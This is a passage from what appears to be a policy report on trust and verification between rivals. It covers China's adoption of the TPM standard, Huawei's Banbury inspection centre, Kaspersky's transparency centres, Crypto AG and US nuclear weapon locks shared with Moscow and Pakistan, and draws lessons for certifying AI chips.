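The open specification cannot explain the change, because the design was already public when China restricted foreign TPMs in 2007. But Nationz could not have built a compatible chip if the design had been secret.

Publication and ISO approval did not guarantee a sound design, either. In 2018 researchers reported a flaw in the TPM 2.0 specification that let an attacker reset the registers and forge the start-up record. In 2017 others had found that Infineon's code generated weak keys in many TPMs, so an attacker could work out the private key from the public one. No one could have found the Infineon flaw by reading the specification, because it describes how a TPM should behave and each manufacturer writes its own code.

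Support for national algorithms is the explanation that best fits the timing, because it was new in version 2.0. It also gave China something it wanted anyway. The 2015 standard supported SM3 three years before ISO standardised SM3 itself, and SM4 six years before ISO added it to its main standard for block ciphers.

Local manufacture also mattered, but China had already insisted on it in 2007. Version 2.0 added a way for a Chinese company to satisfy its own regulator and the international standard with one chip. Local manufacture and algorithm choice are hard to separate as explanations. Beijing would have gained much less from algorithm choice if only American companies could make the chips, and less from a Chinese factory that had to build around RSA and SHA-1.

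Commercial interest explains why companies on both sides did the work. The Trusted Computing Group announced that Huawei had taken a seat on its board. Huawei sells servers in China and abroad, so it gains from a design that suits both markets. Microsoft had been building TPM features into Windows since Vista, and in *Governments recognize the importance of TPM 2.0 through ISO adoption* it urged countries to use the ISO approval to promote wider commercial adoption. But Chinese companies had been working with the consortium since 2009, so commercial interest alone does not explain what changed by 2015.

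China showed little sign of trusting American technology companies. In May 2014 its central government purchasing office banned Windows 8 from new government computers, according to Chen's *China announces ban on Microsoft’s Windows 8*. China approved the TPM specification a year later, so it evidently did not need to trust Microsoft, one of the consortium's founders, to accept a design that Chinese companies could build themselves.

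The vote also committed China to very little. The World Trade Organization favors international standards, which might have made it harder for China to exclude a foreign TPM that met one. But because the standard included Chinese algorithms, China could require them at home and still cite the standard.

### What China permits and requires now

Approval at ISO did not open the Chinese market to foreign TPMs. In 2021, when Microsoft required TPM 2.0 for Windows 11, press reports still described foreign TPMs as banned in China, and some computers with Hengzhi chips could not install the new system normally.

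China has since rewritten its encryption rules, and it is unclear how much of the 2007 restriction survives. The current law, as quoted by Han Kun Law Offices, requires an import licence for commercial cryptography that can encrypt data and "concerns national security or public interests", but exempts products for mass consumption. A TPM in a laptop on general sale seems to fall under this exemption, but one intended for a government server may not. A published import list determines which products need a licence, whether or not a chip conforms to ISO's standard.

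An importer that needs a license must explain the encryption technology and describe the end user and purpose. The commerce ministry and the encryption regulator then decide, as Inside Privacy's *China Publishes Lists and Rules Related to Import and Export* explains. According to Digital Policy Alert, the regulations in force since July 2023 allow 45 working days for an application, but imports that affect national security or the public interest need State Council approval, and that approval has no deadline.

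China also still maintains its own specifications, including a TCM interface standard separate from the TPM standard. In July 2025, the national cybersecurity standards committee announced a revision of its trusted-computing standard for servers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Standardisation Administration issued plan for the revision of recommended national standard*. Both the TCM and server standards are formally recommended, so they do not by themselves oblige every company to install a Chinese module, but a regulator or state purchaser can still require one.

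ISO's members will soon have to consider the TPM again, since a draft to replace the 2015 edition reached the enquiry stage in 2026.

### A chip without a denial origin

Companies that wanted to sell computers everywhere created the TPM, and they did not design it to keep anything from China. Arthur and colleagues write that early TPMs did not have to include algorithms for encrypting data in bulk, partly because these would have made the chips harder to export. A location check, by contrast, would be added to a chip to help enforce export controls.

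The TPM also did not report to a foreign government. Early versions needed the owner's authorisation to create the identity keys used for attestation, and the designers added ways to prove that a TPM was genuine without revealing which one it was. An export agency, however, needs to know exactly which chip it is checking. China's approval of the TPM is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a device whose main purpose was to enforce American controls.

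Local manufacture would also be harder to apply to mutual verification. When a Chinese company buys a Chinese-made TPM, the buyer is the one who has to trust it. If China made the devices that reported on its own data centres, American inspectors would have to trust them too, and would have the same reasons for suspicion that Chinese regulators had about foreign chips.

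## Source-code inspection at Huawei and Kaspersky

Source code is the text that programmers write, which a compiler turns into a binary that a machine can run. A buyer who reads a product's source code can learn things that no specification contains. For example, the weak keys in Infineon's TPMs came from Infineon's own code.

Huawei of China and Kaspersky of Russia have both let Western governments read their code. Unlike in the H20 dispute, the suspicion came from Western buyers, who worried about what Beijing or Moscow could do through the products. Neither company built its products to keep anything from the West, so Britain and the United States must have had other reasons for eventually rejecting them.

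### The centre at Banbury

BT, Britain's largest telephone company, signed a contract with Huawei in 2005 as part of a £10 billion network upgrade. Officials had known of Huawei's interest since 2003 but did not tell ministers until 2006, according to *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by the Intelligence and Security Committee, the group of parliamentarians who oversee Britain's intelligence agencies. In 2008 the Security Service warned that the Chinese state might be able to exploit weaknesses in the equipment to get into BT's network. Other operators were buying from Huawei by then, and the government proposed a permanent inspection centre. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010.

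Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff. In January 2013 it had 22 staff, all British, and its director had been a senior official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Staff needed the security clearance that Britain requires of its own intelligence officers, so GCHQ could in effect veto appointments. Huawei therefore showed its code to people whom a foreign intelligence agency had approved. It had a commercial reason to do so, since a good record in Britain might reassure governments elsewhere.

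The committee had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre. It called the actual arrangement "self-policing" and wanted GCHQ to employ the staff. The National Security Adviser reviewed the question and disagreed, in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would make it harder to give outsiders full access to code and engineers, so the adviser proposed an oversight board instead.

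A senior GCHQ official chaired the board from 2014, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Government departments and telecom operators also had seats. Members tried to reach consensus, but GCHQ could decide if they failed. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre could act independently of Huawei's headquarters.

Huawei paid for the inspections and the buyer's intelligence agency supervised them, so this was not neutral certification. But each side had something to lose if the other cheated, and the board published harsh criticism of Huawei's engineering in its 2018, 2019 and 2020 reports. Every board member, including Huawei's own executives, approved all three.

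### Matching source code to shipped software

An inspector can learn about a telephone exchange by reading source code only if that code produced the binary running there. To check this, the inspector can compile the source and compare the result with the binary the manufacturer shipped. The two can differ, because compilers often add harmless details such as the date, but the inspector must be able to explain every difference. Engineers call a successful match "binary equivalence".

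The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to supply all the code, and did so during 2017. The centre had worked from incomplete copies for most of its first seven years. The board did not accuse Huawei of hiding anything in the missing code, but the centre could not have ruled this out.

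Having the complete source code did not solve the problem. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* explains that Huawei could not reliably produce the same binary twice from the same source. Engineers from both sides worked on four trial products and got one of them, a piece of broadband equipment, to build repeatably. A year later, no British operator had been able to install that version because it depended on other software versions that operators' networks lacked.

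*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) traces the trouble to the way Huawei built its software. The company compiled it on virtual machines that still held leftovers from earlier jobs. Some of its compilers were long out of support, and some gave different results from one run to the next. The centre could not recreate many of these conditions and doubted that continuing was worthwhile until Huawei had rebuilt the whole process. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) reports improvement, but each match still took a special project.

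| Year of inspection | Products evaluated | Matching source to binary | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | One of four trial products built repeatably | "A significant number" |
| 2018 | 39 | Checks on the other three unfinished | Several hundred, counting other issues |
| 2019 | 42 | Eight product builds verified | Significantly more than in 2018 |

An inspector who finds that a binary differs from its source code learns that something is wrong with the build process, but cannot easily tell whether the cause is carelessness or deliberate tampering. The designers of a chip mechanism could avoid much of this ambiguity by requiring repeatable builds from the start, which is far easier than repairing a process that thousands of engineers already use.

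Having several versions to inspect made the work harder still. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to examine each one. Huawei said they all belonged to a single global product line, but the centre had no evidence of that, so it could not rely on what inspectors in other countries had learned.

### Hundreds of defects and no proven backdoor

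Even a perfect match shows only that the inspectors have read the right code. The code itself can still be poor, as much of Huawei's was.

One example concerns OpenSSL, a widely used free library for encrypting internet traffic. A sensible manufacturer keeps one up-to-date copy of such a library in a product. One version of Huawei's software for 4G base stations contained 70 full copies from four releases, plus 304 partial copies. The next version the centre examined had six full copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

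Source code can also mislead someone who reads it quickly. Programs constantly copy data between parts of memory, and a copy that overruns its space can let an attacker take control. Huawei told its programmers to use safe copying functions that check the size first. The centre found that about 11% of the direct calls to copying functions in the code for one exposed circuit board still used unsafe versions. It also found lines that gave an unsafe function a safe-sounding name, so a programmer or auditor would see the word "safe" while the machine ran the unsafe version. The oversight board thought that some developers might be hiding bad practice rather than fixing it.

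In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei broadband equipment, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that deals with Huawei, ordered the company to correct them. Huawei met the deadline for the patch but, in making it, added a command that could switch off some of the product's other protections.

The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. The board had said that the flaws it knew about looked like poor engineering, but it mostly could not match the products' code to the binaries in use. In its reply to the 2019 findings, Huawei (2019) wrongly announced that the board had confirmed its equipment had no backdoors. GCHQ had told the parliamentary committee in 2008 that with more than a million lines of code it was "just impossible" to be sure of finding everything. A deliberate flaw would also be easier to hide among several hundred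 accidental ones.

More inspection led to less confidence. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* said that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". From 2018 the board gave only "limited assurance". Its reasons concerned the software, which the inspectors now understood better, and did not include relations with China.

The centre's procedure for reporting flaws could also cause problems if a treaty copied it. Normally the centre told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. For flaws of national significance, it could withhold the full details from Huawei while Britain protected its own networks, as it did in 2019. This is reasonable for a customer, but Huawei sold equipment in about 140 countries, and during the delay a British intelligence agency knew of a serious weakness that the company could not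 yet fix. An American inspector who found a flaw in a Chinese data centre's monitoring device would be in a similar position, so the parties would have to agree in advance how quickly inspectors must disclose flaws.

### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

Britain initially decided to keep Huawei despite these reports. In January 2020 the government barred "high-risk vendors" from the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and limited them to 35% of the access network, which connects phones to masts. The NCSC (2020) published its supporting advice on 28 January. On 14 July ministers reversed the decision, telling operators to buy no new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and to remove all of it from their networks by the end of 2027 (UK Government, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, 2020).

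Officials pointed to a change in American law, which the NCSC analysed in detail, and did not report finding a backdoor in the meantime. In May 2019 the United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. The listing generally covered foreign products only if more than 25% of their content was American. Huawei had stockpiled parts and could design its own replacements for many others, and the NCSC expected the centre to cope with the modified products.

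On 15 May 2020 the United States closed this route. Its new rule covered chips that Huawei had helped design and that were made anywhere in the world with equipment derived from controlled American technology, however little American content the chips contained. Almost every advanced chip factory uses such equipment. Huawei could redesign its products around other companies' chips, which the NCSC considered risky given Huawei's record, or try to build a supply chain without American technology, which the NCSC called "a truly Herculean task". If Huawei succeeded, the inspectors would have to assess products made in a hurry with design tools that nobody outside the company had examined. The NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in Huawei's new equipment would be extremely hard, and perhaps impossible.

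The rule also threatened the inspections. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was also on the Entity List, so Huawei apparently could no longer send the centre the affected equipment, designs or binaries. The NCSC had the centre moved into a separate company. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei still owned that company indirectly, and the centre completed 24 more product evaluations in 2020 despite the pandemic.

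Not everyone accepted the technical explanation. Meyer wrote in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei’s 5G equipment* (2020) that the government had given in to pressure from Washington and many of its own MPs. A spokesperson for Huawei's British business told Telecoms Tech News (2020) that the decision would raise bills and put Britain in the "digital slow lane". China accused Britain of "politicizing commercial and technological issues" (WorldECR, 2020).

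The official reason explains the ban on new purchases well. It is less convincing as a reason to remove equipment already installed on masts, because the American rule had not changed that equipment and the centre had examined much of it. The NCSC did worry that future sanctions might stop Huawei from maintaining it, but that concern was about repairs and spare parts rather than spying. The government also advised fibre broadband operators to stop buying from Huawei within about two years, but did not order them to remove the equipment they had. Most likely, the sanctions provided a sound technical reason for something many politicians already wanted.

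American export controls could interfere with the certification of AI chips in the same way. If a neutral laboratory employed Chinese engineers, sending it the detailed layout of an advanced American chip might require an export licence. A government that offered China neutral certification would have to ensure that its own trade rules let the certifier examine the chip.

### Kaspersky's transparency centres

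Kaspersky, a Moscow company, makes antivirus software, which needs extensive access to a computer. Such software reads the user's files, sends suspicious ones to the manufacturer for analysis and receives new detection rules many times a day.

In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's products. The following month, American newspapers reported that Russian intelligence had used Kaspersky's software to find secret NSA files on a worker's home computer. Kaspersky said that its software had uploaded the files because they contained malicious code, and that staff had deleted them when they realised what the files were. The accounts differ about who received the files, but in both the software did what antivirus software normally does, so an inspector looking for a hidden function would not have found one.

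Kaspersky announced its Global Transparency Initiative that October. It opened a review centre in Zurich in November 2018 and later added others in cities including Madrid, São Paulo and Kuala Lumpur. At these centres, governments and business customers could read the source code and the detection rules. They could also compile the code and compare the result with the released product, a check that had been difficult at Banbury.

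By late 2020 Kaspersky had moved the processing of suspicious files from users in Europe, North America and several Asian countries to data centres in Zurich. A Big Four accounting firm audited how Kaspersky developed and released its detection rules, and the testing company TÜV Austria certified its data security. The accountants checked whether Kaspersky protected its updates against unauthorised changes, so their audit would not have covered a change that Kaspersky's managers authorised on orders from the Russian government.

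Germany's cybersecurity agency warned against Kaspersky products in March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It said Russia might force the company to take part in an attack or use the company without its knowledge. Kaspersky challenged the warning, but an administrative court in Cologne ruled against it on 1 April. The judges thought programmers in Russia might still be able to reach European data stored in Switzerland. They also considered it practically impossible to monitor the source code and updates permanently, because there was too much code and it changed too often.

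### The American prohibition of 2024

On 20 June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States. New sales had to stop on 20 July and updates on 29 September. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also enforces the controls on AI chips, made the decision.

The department did not claim to have found a malicious function in the code. It argued that Kaspersky was subject to Russian law and had to comply with the Russian government's requests for information. It also argued that Kaspersky's software gave the company access to customers' data, and that the company could install malicious software or withhold essential updates. It added that other companies built Kaspersky's code into their own products, so some customers would not know they were using it.

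Kaspersky had offered to let a trusted third party verify its products. The company later said that under this proposal it would have processed users' data locally, and independent reviewers would have checked both the data it received and the updates it sent out. The department replied that only a complete ban would address the risk, given Russia's ability to carry out cyberattacks and to influence or direct the company. Kaspersky answered that the decision was based on "the present geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns" rather than a proper evaluation of its products.

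Kaspersky was right that the department had relied on what might happen. But the department was worried about an order that Moscow had not yet given, and no review of existing code could rule one out. Independent reviewers could have delayed a suspicious update, but they would have had to understand each update within hours, because slow updates leave customers exposed to new attacks.

Kaspersky's exit from the American market showed that an update can replace one program with another. In September 2024 its software deleted itself from many American customers' computers and installed a different company's antivirus program, UltraAV. Kaspersky presumably wanted to avoid leaving customers unprotected, and it had told them by email that their protection would continue, but many were surprised to find a program they had never chosen. A reviewer who had approved every line of Kaspersky's original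 code would have learned nothing about UltraAV.

The department's reasoning also applies to American companies. Nvidia is subject to American law, and the United States can carry out cyberattacks. If Beijing adopted the same test, it could reject the H20 even if a perfect inspection found nothing wrong. Washington could hardly call that unreasonable, though it could reply that American companies can challenge government orders in independent courts.

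### What inspection achieved

Inspectors at Banbury found flaws and got many of them fixed. Their work also gave the British government enough confidence to keep buying Huawei equipment for almost ten years after the centre opened, and to propose continuing in January 2020, when the United States was urging its allies to stop. Operators have until the end of 2027 to remove the equipment from their 5G networks, so some of it will have been in use even longer.

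Britain always combined inspection with other safeguards, however. Operators limited where Huawei's equipment could go and monitored their networks for unusual traffic, and GCHQ told the parliamentary committee that the centre was one of four parts of its strategy. Britain also had a practical reason to keep buying from Huawei, because very few companies could supply a whole mobile network. The inspections made this dependence more tolerable, and it is hard to say how long Britain would have continued without them.

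The case for Kaspersky's programme is much weaker. The company kept selling to American consumers for almost seven years after the federal order of 2017, but there is no sign that the review centres were the reason, and they did not change the outcome in Washington. Customers could easily switch to one of many other antivirus programs, whereas replacing Huawei's equipment meant sending engineers to thousands of masts.

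### Crypto AG and the value of a Swiss address

Kaspersky chose Switzerland partly for its reputation for neutrality. Crypto AG, a company in the canton of Zug, had profited from the same reputation for decades, selling cipher machines to more than 120 countries, among them Iran, India and Pakistan. In February 2020 the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The two agencies had many of the machines designed so that American and German codebreakers could read the messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained the owner until 2018.

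Crypto AG's customers had paid for a neutral Swiss supplier, but the company was under American and German control. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in November 2020 that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company. Other governments therefore could not have relied on the Swiss authorities to warn them.

The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, because they already suspected the company's Western connections. So being based in a neutral country didn't help the company win over the two states whose trust would have been hardest to gain. A body that certifies AI chips would face the same doubts if it relied on being in Geneva or Singapore. It would do better to show who owns and funds it, who can dismiss its staff and which country's courts can give it orders, and to let experts from both rivals watch it work.

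Moving data to Zurich made a real difference for Kaspersky because the Russian police cannot freely enter a Swiss data centre. But programmers in Moscow still wrote the updates, and the Russian government could still pressure them and their families.

### Country risk in European law

European governments have begun to treat a supplier's home country as a risk in its own right. In January 2020 EU members agreed a set of 5G security measures that included assessing whether a foreign government was likely to interfere with a supplier. Members were to consider the supplier's ownership, links to the state, home country's laws and product quality. The measures were voluntary, and members applied them unevenly.

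In January 2026 the European Commission proposed making such restrictions binding through a revised Cybersecurity Act. The EU could identify countries that pose cybersecurity concerns and require mobile operators to phase out equipment from high-risk suppliers based there. The proposal would also reform the EU's scheme for certifying that products are technically secure. A supplier's product could therefore pass every technical test and still be shut out of the market because of where the supplier is headquartered.

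Such rules treat careful and careless companies from the same country alike, and give both little reason to open their code. But unlike code review, they address the danger that a government may order a company to change its product after the inspection.

That danger is smaller for products that seldom change. Antivirus software needs constant updates, and Huawei's base stations needed large and frequent patches. A device that only measures how quickly a chip answers a signal could run for years on the same few thousand lines of code. Joint signing of updates would also protect the device from a government that pressured its own manufacturer.

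## Sharing American nuclear weapon locks with Moscow and Pakistan

Huawei and Kaspersky needed foreign buyers to accept a finished product. A government that wants a rival to lock its nuclear weapons can instead explain how a lock works and let the rival build one. The United States did roughly that with the Soviet Union in the 1960s. After 2001 it also helped Pakistan secure its arsenal, but journalists still disagree about whether that help included advice on locks.

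### A lock for weapons in allied countries

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that stops people from arming or detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A November 2007 New York Times article by David Sanger and William Broad, reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2007), describes it as a switch in the firing circuit that requires the user to enter a numeric code before the weapon will start its arming sequence. Most locks disable themselves after a fixed number of wrong codes. Some also set off a small explosion that ruins the warhead.

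The hard part of designing a nuclear weapon lock is burying it so deep in the weapon that nobody can wire around it. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) quotes a weapons designer who thought that bypassing one should be like "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". The principle is easy to understand, but the protection depends on warhead details that governments keep secret.

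According to Bellovin, the locks are meant to stop several groups, including terrorists and rogue American troops, but the original motivation was concern about America's allies. In the early 1960s the United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe for allied forces to use in a war under joint arrangements, and it worried that an ally might use one without permission.

In May 1962 President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him options for locking these weapons. Kennedy ordered a crash programme the following month (Executive Office of the President, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). By March 1963 the programme had the highest national priority (National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963).

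The lock was therefore originally meant for denial, although it denied allies the use of American weapons rather than denying a rival a technology. For an allied pilot, it also worked like a kill switch, because the bomb was useless until an American released the code. If a country fits the same lock to its own bomb and sets its own code, no foreigner has that power.

### What Washington told Moscow in the 1960s

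Kennedy's officials wanted the Soviet Union to have similar safeguards, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, spoke publicly at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan, about American measures against unauthorised use. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published the speech in 1963 as *Arms Restraint in Military Decisions*, so anyone in Moscow could read it.

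Washington told the Soviet Union about the idea of the locks and some general principles behind them, but is not known to have shared any equipment or full designs, which American secrecy law protected. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which later complicated this kind of help, did not yet exist.

The Soviet Union developed technical controls of its own. Khan (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, refers to the technological tools that both superpowers used in the Cold War to keep central control of their weapons. It is hard to say how much the American disclosure contributed, because Soviet leaders had strong reasons to stop their own officers from firing without orders, and their engineers could have thought of a coded switch without help. The episode is good evidence that a rival can use an idea of American origin, but weaker evidence that the American disclosure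 led the Soviet Union to use it.

### Warhead safety exchanges with Russia

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the US government mainly feared that Russia might lose control of its weapons and nuclear material. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. It let specialists from their weapons laboratories discuss subjects that had been almost entirely off limits, as long as the information was unclassified.

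According to Sanger and Broad, who cite federal nuclear scientists, both governments declassified some warhead information, which let the specialists discuss more. This exchange went well beyond a public speech, but it did not include the locks themselves, and Russia already had its own. American money and equipment for Russia went largely into physical protection and keeping track of nuclear material, which did not require Russian engineers to put an American component inside a warhead.

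The United States had helped France, an ally, with weapon design while supplying even less. In the early 1970s, American scientists began listening to the French describe possible warheads and indicating whether they were on the right track. Officials called this "negative guidance", or "20 questions". The French still had to produce each design themselves, and the Americans could say that they had not handed one over. But the method requires the recipient to describe its weapons to the supplier, so it suits an ally much better than a rival.

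### What the law allowed for Pakistan

American officials debated sharing security techniques with Pakistan after its first nuclear tests in 1998, and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 1998 the Clinton administration still hoped that Pakistan would give up its weapons. By late 2001 the United States was preparing to invade neighbouring Afghanistan, and some officials feared that the Taliban would look for Pakistani warheads.

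Many government nuclear experts wanted to offer Pakistan the locks. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told Sanger and Broad that the United States should help any country that acquires nuclear weapons prevent their unauthorised use. Lawyers and State Department officials concluded that sharing the locks would break American law and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some officials also feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from a lock.

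Columbia Journalism Review's *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (2007) describes what the United States could legally share. It could often share equipment that also had uses outside nuclear weapons, such as fencing or radiation detectors, but not equipment useful only in a weapon, even if it was meant to make the weapon safer. George Bunn, who had helped to draft the treaty, thought its text was unclear on whether officials could explain how locks worked, but he was "reasonably confident" that other American and international rules prohibited it.

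Khan's *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* points out that American law makes an exception for the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. These include Russia and China but not Pakistan. The Clinton administration still refused to share the locks with China in the 1990s, because its experts thought that sharing them might help China improve its warheads and reveal how American ones worked.

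### Conflicting reports about the help Pakistan received

The Bush administration spent almost $100 million over six years securing Pakistan's arsenal, according to Sanger and Broad. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, puts the amount appropriated between 2001 and 2007 at more than $100 million. The money paid for training in the United States, an unfinished training centre in Pakistan, and equipment that ranged from helicopters to nuclear detectors. Pakistan often declined to show American officials where or how it used the equipment, because doing so could have revealed the location of its weapons.

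The reports conflict on whether the programme included locks:

- In February 2004 NBC reported that some of the money was helping Pakistan to develop "secret authorization codes". Robert Windrem, the producer, later told Columbia Journalism Review that several American and Pakistani sources had described "table top" discussions of how locks work. In November 2007 Windrem wrote for MSNBC that the United States had secretly provided both technology and training for this purpose in 2003.
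- Sanger and Broad reported later that month that the Bush administration had decided it could not share the system. Lewis (2007), in *No PALs For Paks*, took this as a definitive answer.
- Pakistan's Foreign Office called the New York Times article exaggerated. It described the cooperation as "rudimentary training and ideas" and some basic equipment, all within Pakistan's "red lines", according to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007).

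Most of these accounts are consistent if American specialists explained the principles of a lock but did not supply one. Sanger and Broad report that the United States had in the past shared "ideas — but not technologies", which allows for this explanation, but they do not say with whom. The Foreign Office also acknowledged receiving ideas, though for "security and surveillance" rather than for locks. Windrem's claim that technology changed hands is harder to reconcile with the other accounts. Lewis was probably right about hardware, but the article did not settle whether Americans had given advice.

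What Pakistan built is just as uncertain. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who worked in the military body that manages the arsenal, writes that Pakistani warheads "likely" have codes built in at assembly. A warhead would work only after the National Command Authority approved its use and the managing body released the codes. Khan doubts that these controls match what the superpowers had. The government does not publish the details, and no outside body has certified the system.

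### How well sourced is the kill-switch report?

Sanger and Broad wrote that the Pakistanis suspected any American technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the Americans turn the weapons off. This claim has become the best-known part of the Pakistani episode, but the evidence for it is thin. Chinese regulators later raised the same suspicion about Nvidia's H20 chip.

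Sanger and Broad give no source for the sentence. They say they drew on American officials and nuclear experts, and they quote no Pakistani who expressed the fear. Lewis's post repeats the passage word for word, so it is not independent confirmation. Sanger and Broad also describe, again without naming a source, a broader suspicion in Pakistan's military that the aid programme was a cover for learning how to find and, if necessary, disable the arsenal.

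Khan, whose account was published in 2009, was much closer to the decision but also had an interest in defending Pakistan's record. When Secretary of State Colin Powell offered help in 2001, Khan writes, the managing body accepted training but declined technology transfers, which it saw as intrusive or likely to compromise secrecy. Khan's specific objection to American locks is that Pakistan would have had to reveal details of its weapon designs to have them fitted, not that the locks might contain a kill switch.

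The two explanations are compatible, and Khan's account makes the fear of a kill switch plausible. American newspapers were speculating about plans to seize Pakistan's weapons, and Khan says such reports strengthened the belief that Pakistan had to protect its nuclear sites "as much from allies as from hostile groups". An officer who believed that would have had good reason to worry about a sealed American component in a warhead. Some Pakistani officials probably did fear a kill switch, but the public evidence does not show that this fear decided the matter. If Washington never offered a lock, as Sanger and Broad's account implies, Pakistan may never have had to make a formal decision about one.

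It would also have been hard to remove the fear by letting Pakistan inspect the locks. Pakistani engineers would have wanted to take several apart, and some American officials opposed sharing the locks because Pakistan might learn from them. Pakistan could not have let American engineers check that a lock worked properly inside a warhead without showing them the warhead. An AI chip mechanism could avoid much of this problem if it were a separate part, like flexHEG's guarantee processor.

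### Ding's argument about technical cooperation

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, uses the history of these locks in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) to ask when a state can transfer safety technology to a rival. Ding argues that this depends on the technology as well as on the desire to make the rival safer. A supplier can pass on a simple safeguard by describing it, but a complex one depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers learn by working together and cannot easily write down. Such close work can expose weapon secrets, so it is more likely to succeed where experts from the two countries already trust each other.

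| Episode | What the United States shared | Main obstacle to sharing more |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | The idea and general principles | Secrecy about weapon design |
| Russia, from 1994 | Technical information, some of it newly declassified | Secrecy, though both sides relaxed it |
| China, 1990s | No lock technology | Fear of improving Chinese warheads and exposing American ones |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Training, basic equipment and possibly the principles of locks | Law, American secrecy and Pakistani secrecy |

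The Soviet episode fits Ding's argument, since a public speech was enough to convey the idea of a coded switch. But it is a weak test, because the United States would not have sent warhead components to Moscow in 1962, however simple they were.

Comparing Russia with China is more useful. The law permitted sharing with both, yet Washington exchanged far more with Russia. American and Russian weapons scientists had worked together since the late 1980s, when they measured each other's nuclear tests, and those contacts probably made the exchange easier. But Russia was also no longer an enemy in the 1990s, and it already had warheads as advanced as America's, so it had less to learn from a leak. Ding's explanation is plausible, but we can't tell from these two cases how much each factor mattered.

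The legal ruling would have blocked a transfer of hardware to Pakistan even if the lock had been simple and the scientists had trusted each other. The aid programme brought specialists from the two countries together for years, but one former American official told Sanger and Broad that "you are never sure what you really accomplished". The Americans had gained little access, and Khan's account suggests that Pakistan intended to keep it limited.

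RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the Soviet precedent to AI. It agrees with Ding that early contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. But it suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical cooperation, which could advance Chinese AI, and stick to subjects such as incident reporting. This advice would be hard to follow for chip mechanisms, because China could not assess them without technical discussions.

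### Taking the idea and refusing the device

Windrem thinks the distinction between sharing ideas and sharing technology is mostly semantic, because any country that can build a nuclear weapon can easily build a lock for it. That is a fair point about proliferation, since the recipient gets a lock either way. But the difference matters a lot to the recipient, because a country that builds its own lock chooses the parts, knows what is inside and sets the codes. Bad advice could still mislead it, as Dual EC misled people who trusted the NSA, but a coded switch is far easier to understand than a random-number generator.

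Khan describes a similar distinction in Pakistan's attitude to foreign equipment. Pakistan was keen to acquire American detectors for ports and border crossings, but was unlikely to accept foreign-made sensors at any of its sensitive sites. Although it distrusted the supplier, its willingness to use a device depended on how close the device would come to its weapons.

Sharing even a perfectly trustworthy lock also carries a risk. Khan notes that a country confident in its locks may feel safer dispersing its weapons among troops in the field, which could make their use more likely and offset some of the safety the locks provide.

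A lock on a country's own weapons mainly has to satisfy that country. Washington could not inspect Soviet locks, but it could expect Moscow to make them work because Soviet leaders did not want rogue launches either. A party to an AI agreement, however, may benefit if a check fails. A location check that China built from published principles would therefore still have to convince American inspectors, as would a Chinese-made Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

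## Seismic stations for verifying a nuclear test ban

When a seismic station monitors a nuclear test ban, the country that receives the data (the "monitor") worries that the data are false, while the country where the station stands (the "host") worries that it also collects intelligence. Engineers at an American weapons laboratory worked for almost two decades on how to satisfy both. An international network for detecting nuclear tests now has stations in the United States, Russia and China.

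### Listening for Soviet explosions

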